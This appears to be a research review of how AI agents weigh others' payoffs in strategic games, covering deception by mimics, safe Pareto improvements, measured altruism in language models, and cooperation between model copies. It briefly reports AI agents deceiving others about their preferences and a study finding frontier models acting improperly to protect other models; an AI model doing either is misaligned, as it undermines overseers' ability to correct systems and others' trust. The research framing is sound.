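The result depends on which preferences are possible. If agents in the duopoly differ only in their concern weights and can see each other's, a weight of −1/3 survives, because any other weight earns less against it. But suppose some newcomers act like the existing agents when facing them, and restrict output to 1/4 each when facing one another. Two newcomers then earn 1/8 each instead of 3/32, so they spread. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya found that when players almost always observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes, those that maximize the players' total material payoff, are stable. In the duopoly, the efficient outcome for the firms is the monopoly price.

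These results can fail when there are mimics, which signal a preference for cooperation and then defect. In Heller and Mohlin's model, players can give up some payoff to become more sophisticated, which gives them some chance of deceiving less sophisticated opponents about their preferences and intentions. When deception fails, each player sees the other's true preferences.

Heller and Mohlin find that even here, in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If players can also punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from breaking it is smaller than the effective cost of deception. This cost is the payoff a player gives up to be more sophisticated, divided by the chance that the extra sophistication fools the least sophisticated opponents, taken at the level of sophistication where this ratio is smallest.

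In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, a country gains 0.6 by breaking mutual restraint. Suppose a population of agents plays this game, and the only available upgrade for deceiving others costs 0.3. The effective cost of deception is 0.3 divided by the share of naive opponents the upgrade fools. If it fools a quarter of them, the effective cost is 1.2, which exceeds the gain of 0.6, so restraint can last. If it fools three quarters, the effective cost falls to 0.4 and restraint collapses. Low-cost, convincing deception by AI agents would therefore undermine cooperation even if most agents were honest.

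The model assumes that players of equal sophistication always see each other's preferences. It also assumes random matching, which would be wrong if agents mostly interacted with others of the same type, as copies of one AI system might.

### Agents that bargain badly

Agents that faithfully serve different principals may also fail to reach a bargain that all of them would prefer to conflict. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that neither good values nor great intelligence rules this out. Both governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to it. Intelligent agents may disagree about what division is fair, and may have committed to rejecting unfair offers to avoid being exploited.

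Human bargainers from different societies make different offers. Torges cites a study of the ultimatum game in which average offers by Western university students ranged from 42 to 48 percent of the sum, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. AI agents could differ similarly, so that one trained among partners who accept 30 percent offers that amount to one trained to refuse anything below 40 percent.

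Torges thinks developers should deal with this before deployment, either by giving their systems compatible features or by building one system jointly. The developers may find it easier to agree than their systems would, because they don't yet know which arrangement will favour whom. But developers in a close race might each lock in their own approach before they reach an agreement.

### Changing instructions so that nobody loses

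Principals who can't predict how their agents will bargain may still be able to reduce the harm if bargaining fails. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the agents' instructions that leave every principal at least as well off, however the agents would have played.

In one example, two countries claim a desert that contains oil, and each lets a representative decide what to do. If both send an army to demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. The countries could also leave their armies at home, but an armed country would invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 while its victim lost 5. Representatives told to do their best will therefore always arm.

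The countries can instead tell both representatives to stay unarmed and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless dispute instead, and every other outcome is as good as it was.

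Suppose each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium. War then breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country has an expected payoff of 0.75. With the new instructions, each country's expected payoff is 1. The improvement would be larger if the representatives demanded the desert more often, but the countries don't need to estimate its size before they agree.

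The representatives dislike a clash that their countries don't mind, so their preferences no longer match their countries' preferences. A spiteful agent in the duopoly also has preferences that its owner doesn't share, but it enriches its owner at the rival's expense.

In some cases only one side has to change its agent. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, one robot has an incentive to steal a resource that a second robot guards, and each robot also chooses a project. The first robot's owner can rule out theft and adjust the robot's goals so that it chooses between projects as before. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource, and each owner's payoff rises by at least 1 whichever projects the robots choose.

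### What safe improvements require

Both sides' instructions must be visible and binding. A country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion, so each country has to instruct its representative to follow the new rules only if the other side has given similar instructions. If the representatives are computer programs that can read each other's code, giving these conditional instructions can be an equilibrium. The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this fragile because different organisations' agents will often have different code. A less fragile program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and makes the same choice as the simulated opponent.

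The 2024 paper *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* takes another approach, which it calls renegotiation. The agents first work out what they would have done by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs allow a change, the agents switch to an outcome that is better for both.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that agents never choose an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption seems doubtful for agents that respond to context. A representative who knows that an unarmed clash is harmless might demand the desert more often, unless its instructions or rewards actually make it dislike the clash. Researchers could test directly whether AI agents would treat the two games alike.

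The principals must also agree on which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. They found that safe improvements were much more common, and larger, when the players could first play a symbolic game and then pay each other according to its result. But payments tended to make choosing between improvements harder, because the players can divide the gains in many ways.

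They also propose selling a contract to an outsider. Suppose that in a game of chicken, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if both refuse to swerve and to 6 otherwise. The players agree to make their choices symbolically and never really crash. Beforehand, they sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if both symbolically refuse to swerve. They pay each other so that, apart from the sale price, each ends up with what the original game would have given. Their incentives stay the same, and they keep the sale price. If each player refuses to swerve one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67.

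The buyer may lose money, but the players gain no matter how they play, as long as the contract sells for a positive price. The players must not know the price before they play, since they could infer from it how the buyer expects them to behave. The buyer must also be unable to influence the players, because it would profit from making them more stubborn.

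## What has been measured in AI systems

Models of delegation treat an agent's preferences as known. This was reasonable for some early AI agents because researchers wrote their preferences. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups built social preferences such as inequality aversion into agents that learned by trial and error from a numerical reward. Nobody writes a language model's social preferences as a formula. Training affects how the model treats others, but developers can't look up its concern weight, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

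Researchers usually measure interdependent preferences in AI systems with economic games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest and surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. But cooperation doesn't always come from concern for the other player.

### Why cooperation is hard to interpret

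Suppose two players can contribute tokens to a public good, and each token contributed gives both players 0.6. A contributor loses 0.4 per token, so in a single round only a player with a concern weight above 2/3 should contribute. But if there is another round, and the partner copies the player's last move, each token also brings back 0.6 in that next round. A selfish player then gains 0.2 per token by contributing in every round except the last.

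An early contribution could come from concern for the partner or from expected reciprocity. It could also be a mistake, if the partner was never going to copy another player's contributions. Selfish play is also ambiguous, because a player that looks only one round ahead will miss the gain from contributing.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to solve this identification problem by estimating a model's preferences and its decision-making habits together. They assume that it values outcomes according to

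U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − d|X − Y| + vE]/10

Here X and Y are the total earnings of the model and its partner, and E is an environmental outcome that affects neither player's earnings. m, d and v are the model's weights on money, equality and the environment, and their absolute values add up to 1. The altruism parameter a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. Leaving equality aside, a corresponds to a concern weight of a/(1 − a), so at a = 0.5 the partner's earnings count as much as the model's own.

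The formula can't represent simple spite because *a* can't be negative. A negative *d* rewards a gap in either direction, so it would reward a model that was behind for falling further behind, which is not how a competitive player behaves. A mildly hostile model would probably look indifferent in the results.

Five more parameters describe how the model turns its preferences into choices: how consistently it picks the best action, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat itself, and how often it chooses at random. Consistency is measured by β in a standard rule that makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × its value). With β = 20, a purely selfish model is about seven times as likely to choose one action over another if it earns one more token. Abels and colleagues then look for the values of the preference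 and choice parameters that together make the observed choices most probable.

### Three dilemmas and fifteen tests

Abels and colleagues studied the models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games. Each game lasted one to five rounds. In every round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public goods game, contributions raise the players' total earnings but cost the contributor.
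- In the collective-risk dilemma, the players risk losing part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold.
- In the common-pool resource dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock. Drawing too much lowers the return for both and can make the stock collapse.

The partner was a simple program, and the model's prompt included the partner's rule. Some partners always made the same choice, and others responded to the model's earlier choices. For each game, the researchers generated 500 scenarios with different stakes, starting wealth and partners.

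The same models also took fifteen preference tests, ten of which are established in research on people. In these tests, a model chooses, for example, how to divide money with someone else, or whether to take money or cancel carbon emission permits. No other player responds to the choice.

In the tests, without instructions about what to value, all three models put about equal weight on their own and their partner's money (a concern weight of about 1), but in every game their estimated altruism was close to zero. The models also put less weight on the environment in the games than in the tests, and hardly any on equality in either setting.

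Poor planning can't explain the whole difference. In the final round there is nothing left to plan for, yet all three models earned more for themselves in every game than their test answers predicted. Abels and colleagues don't identify the cause. The established tests are well known, so the models may have learned from their training data how a considerate person answers them, but the study doesn't test this.

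Near-zero altruism did not always leave the partner badly off. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish player has reason to help prevent a loss that would hit both players. Similarly, a purely selfish player in the RAND race can have reason to show restraint when the shared loss is large.

### Instructions and transfer between games

Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 preference profiles and instructed the models to adopt them, using ordinary language such as a user might write. One profile gave no weight to anything. The others put all the weight on money, equality or the environment, or divided it evenly between two or three of them. Profiles that included money came in selfish, balanced and fully altruistic versions, and those that included equality came in versions for and against it.

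The models followed the broad priorities well, as these average estimates show.

| Instructed weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Money 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Environment 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

They were less accurate about the strength of a preference. Profiles with money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced nearly identical estimates in the games, 0.47 and 0.48. The estimates also varied by game. Models instructed to care only about the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

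*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) takes a related approach in the centipede game, where two players take turns deciding how to split a shared resource. Social value orientation is a standard measure of how much weight a person gives to others' welfare, and people who score higher on it cooperate more in this game. According to the paper's title, conditioning language models on this measure improves their behavioural alignment.

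Abels and colleagues then used the preferences and habits they had estimated in one game, without adjustment, to predict choices in another. In most cases, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions based on the models' instructions and the assumption of perfect play. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others. Preference estimates from the tests generally matched those from the games less closely, especially for money and the environment.

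This is good evidence that the estimates capture something more general than a habit in one game. But the transfer test covered only models instructed to follow a profile, and the instructions were the same in every game, which would make the models' choices more alike across games. The researchers also transferred the decision-making habits along with the preferences, which may account for some of the success. They used one wording for each game and profile, and no partner adapted to the model in unexpected ways.

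### Where generosity sits inside a model

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of generosity in a model's internal activity. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give an anonymous stranger. The stranger can't respond, so expected reciprocity can't explain a gift. The model gave away 46 percent on average, compared with about 28 percent for people. When the prompt called it a "selfish decision maker", it gave 22 percent.

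The researchers compared the model's internal activity when its prompt used the word "generous" and when it used "selfish", with a tool that splits that activity into separate features. They picked the 2,048 features that differed most, about 0.02 percent of the total. To test whether these features caused the giving, they ran the generous prompt but gave some features the values they had under the selfish prompt. Doing this for 328 features that were relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing it for 328 features chosen at random from candidates that they had not linked to any kind of task lowered giving by 0.6 points.

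Zhang and colleagues also combined the features into a single adjustment that pushes the model towards generosity or selfishness under a neutral prompt. The adjustment worked in other games too. In a trust game, where an investor sends money to another player who may return some of it, the model normally invested 16 percent of its money. It invested 43 percent when pushed towards generosity and 3 percent when pushed towards selfishness. The adjustment had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't simply changing the size of the numbers the model produced.

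This suggests that the model reuses some of the same internal mechanisms whenever it decides how to treat someone else. Its generosity still varied. It gave a stranger nearly half its money in the dictator game, where it could expect nothing back, but invested only a sixth when it might have got some back. A modeller who took its concern weight from the dictator game would have badly overestimated its investments.

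Reasoning can also change how a model behaves. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated less in a one-round, four-player public goods game when it took more reasoning steps first, based on 100 runs per condition. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. But reasoning doesn't seem to favour selfishness in general, since most of the fairness features Zhang and colleagues found in Llama were among those active in multi-step reasoning.

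### High-stakes games

Most of these experiments involve small sums of imaginary money. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead contains 1,535 scenarios about matters such as military escalation, election manipulation and medical malpractice, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister decides whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Fifteen models played both sides of each scenario, and the researchers counted how often the two sides' choices produced the largest total payoff.

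The models achieved this in 61 percent of cases overall and 47 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, with enormous differences between models.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all fifteen | 47% | 57% |

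Comparing the two games helps separate concern from trust. A player with independent preferences always defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, but will cooperate in a stag hunt if it trusts the other player. Gemini 3 Flash therefore looks like a selfish player that trusts its partner, while Claude 4.5 Opus looks like one with a lot of concern and somewhat less trust.

A model that refuses to defect may be following a moral rule rather than caring how the rival state fares. In many of these scenarios, defecting means doing something most people would consider wrong, such as speeding up the deployment of weapons that kill without human confirmation.

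The story around a game seems to have a large effect on how models play. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the story, the share of socially best results in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs, models chose the selfish equilibrium in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas on average. This suggests that a fixed concern for the other player's payoff does not explain the models' cooperation, because such a concern would remain without the story.

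Letting models communicate or make contracts sometimes made outcomes worse. In games of chicken, messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 26 percent, and contracts raised it to 38 percent. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on, as a selfish player would. This leads to a crash when both sides reason the same way.

A larger simulation found similar differences between models. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, placed 225 copies of a model in a city with nine blocks. An agent's satisfaction was highest in a half-full block, and fell more when the block was too empty than when it was too crowded. Agents in emptier blocks could therefore gain by moving to slightly crowded ones, but this made the group worse off. The prompt told agents to consider both their own satisfaction and everyone's,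 but not how to weigh the two.

Fifty-four percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions raised the group's total without benefiting the agent, as did 52 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. None of o3-mini's actions did, and 55 percent of them lowered the group's total without harming the agent. A public message board raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of altruistic actions from zero to 23 percent.

Li and colleagues describe these tendencies as inherent in the models, but the tendencies don't carry over reliably to other tasks or later versions. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 reached mutual cooperation in fewer than a tenth of Cobben's prisoner's dilemmas, although earlier models from the same developers were the altruistic ones in Li's city. Part of the altruism may also come from Li's prompt, in which the agents were asked to think about the group.

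*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found in 2026 that frontier models sometimes act improperly to protect other models, but their motive is disputed. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found that models gave human colleagues similar protection, but it did not establish why.

### Attitudes to risk

A system's choices in a race also depend on how it feels about risk, which can be mistaken for concern. A cautious system may hold back because it fears for its own payoff. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this attitude in twelve models by asking them to choose between investments. They assumed that a model values an investment at

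V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies), and β is the model's aversion to risk.

All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3. On these estimates, Qwen 3 would prefer an investment with a 10 percent return and a standard deviation of 30 to one with a 5 percent return and a standard deviation of 10, while Ministral 3 would prefer the safer one. Two companies that gave their AI agents identical instructions could therefore take different risks because they had bought different models.

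The models always chose an investment that was better in both respects, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But irrelevant details affected how strongly they preferred one option to another. When two investments were identical, many models favoured one position in the list. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the first two also changed the relative odds of choosing those two. These effects matter most when a model is nearly indifferent, because a small shift can then reverse its choice.

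Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a risk attitude they had chosen, and its choices matched the target closely. They didn't measure concern for others, so their study doesn't show that developers can set a concern weight as precisely.

### People and models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two members of the team had already tested this race on people. As before, a safe choice moves a company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moves it 1.5. The choices also earn the following amounts.

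| This company's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

When the race ends, the company in front wins the prize of 100, or the two share it if they are level. A winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 depending on the version of the game. The loser keeps its earnings from the rounds and faces no setback, and no disaster harms both companies.

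Over the first five rounds, people and models chose unsafe development at these average rates.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

The low rates do not necessarily show concern for the rival. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with the highest level of risk, two companies that are always safe earn 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, it wins the race and its expected earnings rise to about 99, while its rival's fall to 8.6. A company that could do this without provoking a response would need a concern weight of about 0.8 to refrain.

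But a company may also stay safe because it expects the rival to make an unsafe choice too and catch up, because it overestimates the risk, or because it hasn't noticed that half a step is enough to win. Pham and colleagues tested how well one model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The Claude models in the table are much stronger, so they may have understood the game better.

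The pattern of a player's choices is more informative than the average. People's choices depended most on their opponent's previous move, which suggests reciprocity. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 responded to the risk of a setback instead. Pham and colleagues noticed that it nearly always made the unsafe choice when the risk was low and the safe choice when it was high. Its opponent was another copy doing the same, so the two appeared to be responding to each other, but concern for the rival isn't needed to explain their choices.

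GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but its opponent's last move was a poor predictor of its next choice, whereas that move was the best predictor of what people would do. People also varied more than most of the models did. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into only two. A company that deployed thousands of copies of one model might therefore see far more uniform behaviour than it would from thousands of employees.

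Instructions again had a strong effect. Models given the most risk-seeking description of their company's executive made unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often than models given the most cautious description. People's risk tolerance, measured before the race, had almost no relationship with how they played.

### What a modeller can assume about a deployed system

The safest assumption is that an operator's instructions will shift a system's concern for others in the intended direction. If a company tells its agent to care only about the company's profit, a concern weight near zero is a reasonable first estimate. Telling the agent to treat a rival's interests as equally important should raise the weight considerably, but not necessarily to exactly 1.

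A system without such instructions is harder to predict. In games with explicit payoffs, independent preferences are a fair starting assumption, since play was mostly selfish in both Abels's games and Cobben's bare payoff tables. In situations described in words, with obvious moral stakes, models differ too widely to justify any single default assumption.

A modeller can instead check whether the uncertainty affects the prediction. In Abels's study, the tests put the models' concern weights at about 1, while the games put the same models' weights at about 0. In the RAND race with a shared cost of 1, if a country's rival held back, the country would also hold back if guided by a system with a weight of 1, but would accelerate if guided by a system with a weight of 0. With a shared cost of 3, mutual restraint is an equilibrium at either weight, and the weight affects only how much trust is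 necessary, which is 53 percent at a weight of 0 and none at a weight of 1.

The weight a system places on a rival's payoff could be negative. None of these experiments measured how much a model would give up just to make a rival worse off, and a company could instruct its agent to put beating a competitor first. A direct test would give the deployed system, with its real instructions, a series of choices that change only the rival's payoff. Further choices could then measure how much of its own payoff the system would give up to help or harm the rival.

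Such a test would need repeating whenever the developer updated the model or the operator changed its instructions. Providers withdrew two of the fifteen models Cobben tested, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, before the researchers could run them again.

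## Shared values, copies and correlated choices

Two rival AI developers could easily end up relying on the same model. Suppose each asks a copy of it whether to race or hold back, and each copy advises only its own developer. It is tempting to expect the copies to cooperate because they are the same, but they can be the same in different ways:

- **Shared goals.** Both copies want the same outcome, such as safe AI, whoever builds it.
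- **Parallel goals.** Each copy wants its own developer to win.
- **Correlated choices.** The copies tend to choose alike because they run the same program.

Two copies of an AI system can make the same choices even if their goals are opposed, and unrelated systems can share a goal. Systems can share values, be copies of each other or make correlated choices without either caring how the other fares, so their preferences can still be independent.

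### Shared goals can still lead to a bad outcome

In a common-interest game, the players' payoffs are equal in every outcome. Suppose both copies want only to catch dangerous flaws in either developer's AI. Each chooses between an old safety test and a better new one, and the results are useful only if both developers use the same test. Both copies then get the following payoff.

| First copy's choice | Second copy chooses the new test | Second copy chooses the old test |
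|---|---|---|
| New test | 10 | 0 |
| Old test | 0 | 6 |

If both copies use the old test, one that switches alone lowers the payoff from 6 to 0. Staying with the old test is therefore an equilibrium, although the copies would prefer that both use the new one. A copy should choose the new test only if it is more than 37.5 percent confident that the other will.

If two copies always receive the same payoff, goodwill between them doesn't change which option either prefers. A copy that gives the other's payoff a positive weight w only multiplies each of its own payoffs by 1 + w, which leaves the ranking of its options the same.

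Being alike can also be a disadvantage. Suppose each copy has time to check only one of two places for flaws. Copies that reason identically will check the same place unless they can randomise or something tells them apart. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen job applicants. If one agent studies CVs and the other studies letters, 73 percent of each firm's hires are highly productive. If both study the same documents, the figure is 69 percent, because the agents make the same mistakes. The paper's experiments suggest that language models do have this weakness, as they were worse than people at giving different answers from each other.

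### The same goal on opposite sides

Two copies that each want "my developer" to win could describe their goals in the same words and still disagree about which outcome is better. One way to find out whether copies have shared or parallel goals is to swap the developers they work for. A copy that wants safe AI, whoever builds it, should give the same advice after the swap, while a copy that wants its own developer to win should now favor its new one.

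Conitzer and Oesterheld expect that different people may use copies of the same software to act for them. If two selfish developers each use a copy that serves them faithfully, neither copy gives weight to the other developer's interests, however alike the copies are.

Correlated choices don't help two developers avoid a race if each cares only about winning. If they are equally matched, each has an even chance of winning whether both race or both hold back. Correlation makes a difference only if both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

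### When a choice is evidence

Suppose each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a developer that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A copy that cares only about its own developer gains 2 by racing if the other holds back, and 1 if the other races.

But the copy might expect the other to make whatever choice it makes. If m is the chance of a match, the expected payoffs are:

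- 3m for holding back
- m + 5(1 − m), or 5 − 4m, for racing

Holding back is better if m is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that agents' choices may be correlated because the agents share an origin, such as the same base model, or because they independently arrive at similar solutions to the same task.

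Counting how often two systems agree is not enough to estimate m. Two unrelated agents that each hold back at random 90 percent of the time will match 82 percent of the time, even though neither one's choice is evidence about the other's. Each expects a payoff of 2.7 from holding back and 4.6 from racing, so it should race.

The threshold also depends on what happens when the copies reason differently. The figure of 5/7 assumes that a match is equally likely whichever choice the copy makes. If the other copy instead follows the same reasoning with probability m and otherwise always races, holding back is still worth 3m but racing is worth only 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that language models that used a similarity score in their calculations usually made this second assumption.

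Exact copies are rare in practice, because the agents would need the same instructions and surrounding software as well as the same model. Agents that share a model but work for rival developers would almost certainly have different instructions.

### Correlation compared with concern

Concern for the other developer can produce the same restraint. If the other copy holds back, a copy with concern weight w gets 3 + 3w from holding back and 5 from racing, so it holds back when w is above 2/3. If the other copy races, it holds back when w is above 1/4. Holding back is therefore dominant when w is above 2/3, meaning it is better whatever the other copy does.

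The difference appears when the opponent changes.

| Opponent | Copy with w = 0.7 | Selfish copy that treats its choice as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy choosing at the same time | Holds back | Holds back |
| An unrelated system | Holds back | Races |
| A copy that has already visibly held back | Holds back | Races |

In the last case, the selfish copy already knows what the other did. Its own choice provides no further evidence, so it takes the 5. A developer that tested copies only against each other would see restraint from both types and might wrongly expect both to show restraint against a competitor's model. The altruistic copy would, but a system that always raced could exploit it.

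Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept that makes the comparison more precise. Two agents following the same strategy are in equilibrium if neither would gain by changing it, given that the other would make the same change with probability b. At b = 0 this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 the agents are exact copies and choose the best strategy that both can follow.

In the dilemma above, mutual racing is stable up to b = 1/4 and mutual restraint is stable from b = 2/3, the same thresholds as for the concern weight. The game is symmetric, so one copy's racing harms the other as much as the other's racing would harm it. Expecting the other to follow along a given fraction of the time therefore has the same effect as giving its payoff that fraction of the weight of one's own.

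This equivalence fails when the problem is trust. In the game with two safety tests, no amount of goodwill removes the bad equilibrium. But a copy that switches to the new test has an expected payoff of 10b. When b is above 0.6, this is more than the 6 from keeping the old test, so the old test is no longer stable. Likewise, in the RAND game with a shared cost of 3, mutual racing remains an equilibrium at any concern weight below 1, but not at a similarity above about 0.35.

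In the earlier service-quality game, two nearly aligned agents undercut each other down to the lowest quality, but similarity can prevent this. If b is above 2/3, the highest quality becomes the only equilibrium. At some lower values of b, the game has no equilibrium of this kind, so the concept makes no prediction.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists think this reasoning is a mistake because one copy's choice doesn't change what the other does. Racing earns more whatever the other does, so they think a selfish copy should race even if it is certain that the other will make the same choice.

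The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that a person will take that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends the causal answer to Newcomb's problem by describing versions that could really happen, in which the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people. Neal argues that taking both boxes is clearly right in these cases, and that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is right for similar reasons.

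Defenders of evidential reasoning reply that two evidential reasoners get 3 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent is part of the world it is predicting, so it should use what it knows about itself to predict similar agents. Two exact copies that receive the same input and involve no randomness will make the same choice, so a copy that races cannot get 5 while the other gets 0. A later paper, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), uses this idea to explain why AI agents that planned ahead settled into stable cooperation.

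A causal theorist can reply that the evidential copies did well only because each had a cooperative opponent, and that either would have done better by racing. This reply seems stronger for near-copies with different instructions, since one really could race while the other held back. Kundu and colleagues doubt that their work will settle which theory is right, but to predict what a particular system will do, a modeller only needs to know how it reasons.

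Neal makes an exception for a predictor that simulates a person's thoughts. Someone facing such a predictor can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in it. If both possibilities are equally likely, the average gain from taking one box is $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends it too. Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human this accurately, but notes that duplicating an AI system would be easy. He leaves open whether the right decision is the same for an AI as for a human.

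The same reasoning could lead a causal reasoner to hold back in the AI dilemma. Suppose a copy thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation run by the rival's system to imitate its choice. If it is a simulation, holding back makes the rival hold back too, and the copy's developer gains at least 3. If the copy is real and holds back, its developer loses at most 2. The average gain from holding back is therefore at least 0.5, provided the copy cares about its real developer even if it is a simulation. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers disagree about how an agent should estimate the chance that it is a simulation.

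### Programs that read each other

Even selfish developers who reason causally can achieve mutual restraint if their systems can read each other's code. In a program game, each developer submits a program, which reads the other program and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither developer would gain by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains why two copies of the program described earlier, which cooperates only with itself, are in equilibrium. A developer that submits anything else makes the other program race, and so gets at most 1 instead of 3. The causal objection doesn't apply, because the code one developer submits does affect what the other's program does.

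A sturdier program, DupocBot, can also cooperate with programs that differ from it. It holds back if it can find a proof, no longer than some limit, that the other program will hold back. Otherwise it races. Two DupocBots both hold back if the limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will. The explanation is related to Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. When DupocBot faces a copy of itself, its code guarantees that it will hold back if it finds a proof that it will, which is the kind of premise the theorem requires.

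Another option is the earlier program that simulates and copies its opponent but cooperates unconditionally 1 percent of the time. A developer whose program always races would get only about 1.04 against it. When two copies simulate each other, the chain of simulations lasts about 100 runs on average before one cooperates unconditionally and ends it. With three players, each run starts nearly two more on average, so the runs multiply, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares this to a hydra.

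Transparency makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two programs that always race are still in equilibrium, and so are many pairs that share the benefits unequally. Developers may also choose programs from different equilibria, and those programs then fail to cooperate with each other.

Visible code can also make threats credible. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the game of chicken to explain the danger. A driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. If both drivers can commit visibly, each has a reason to commit first.

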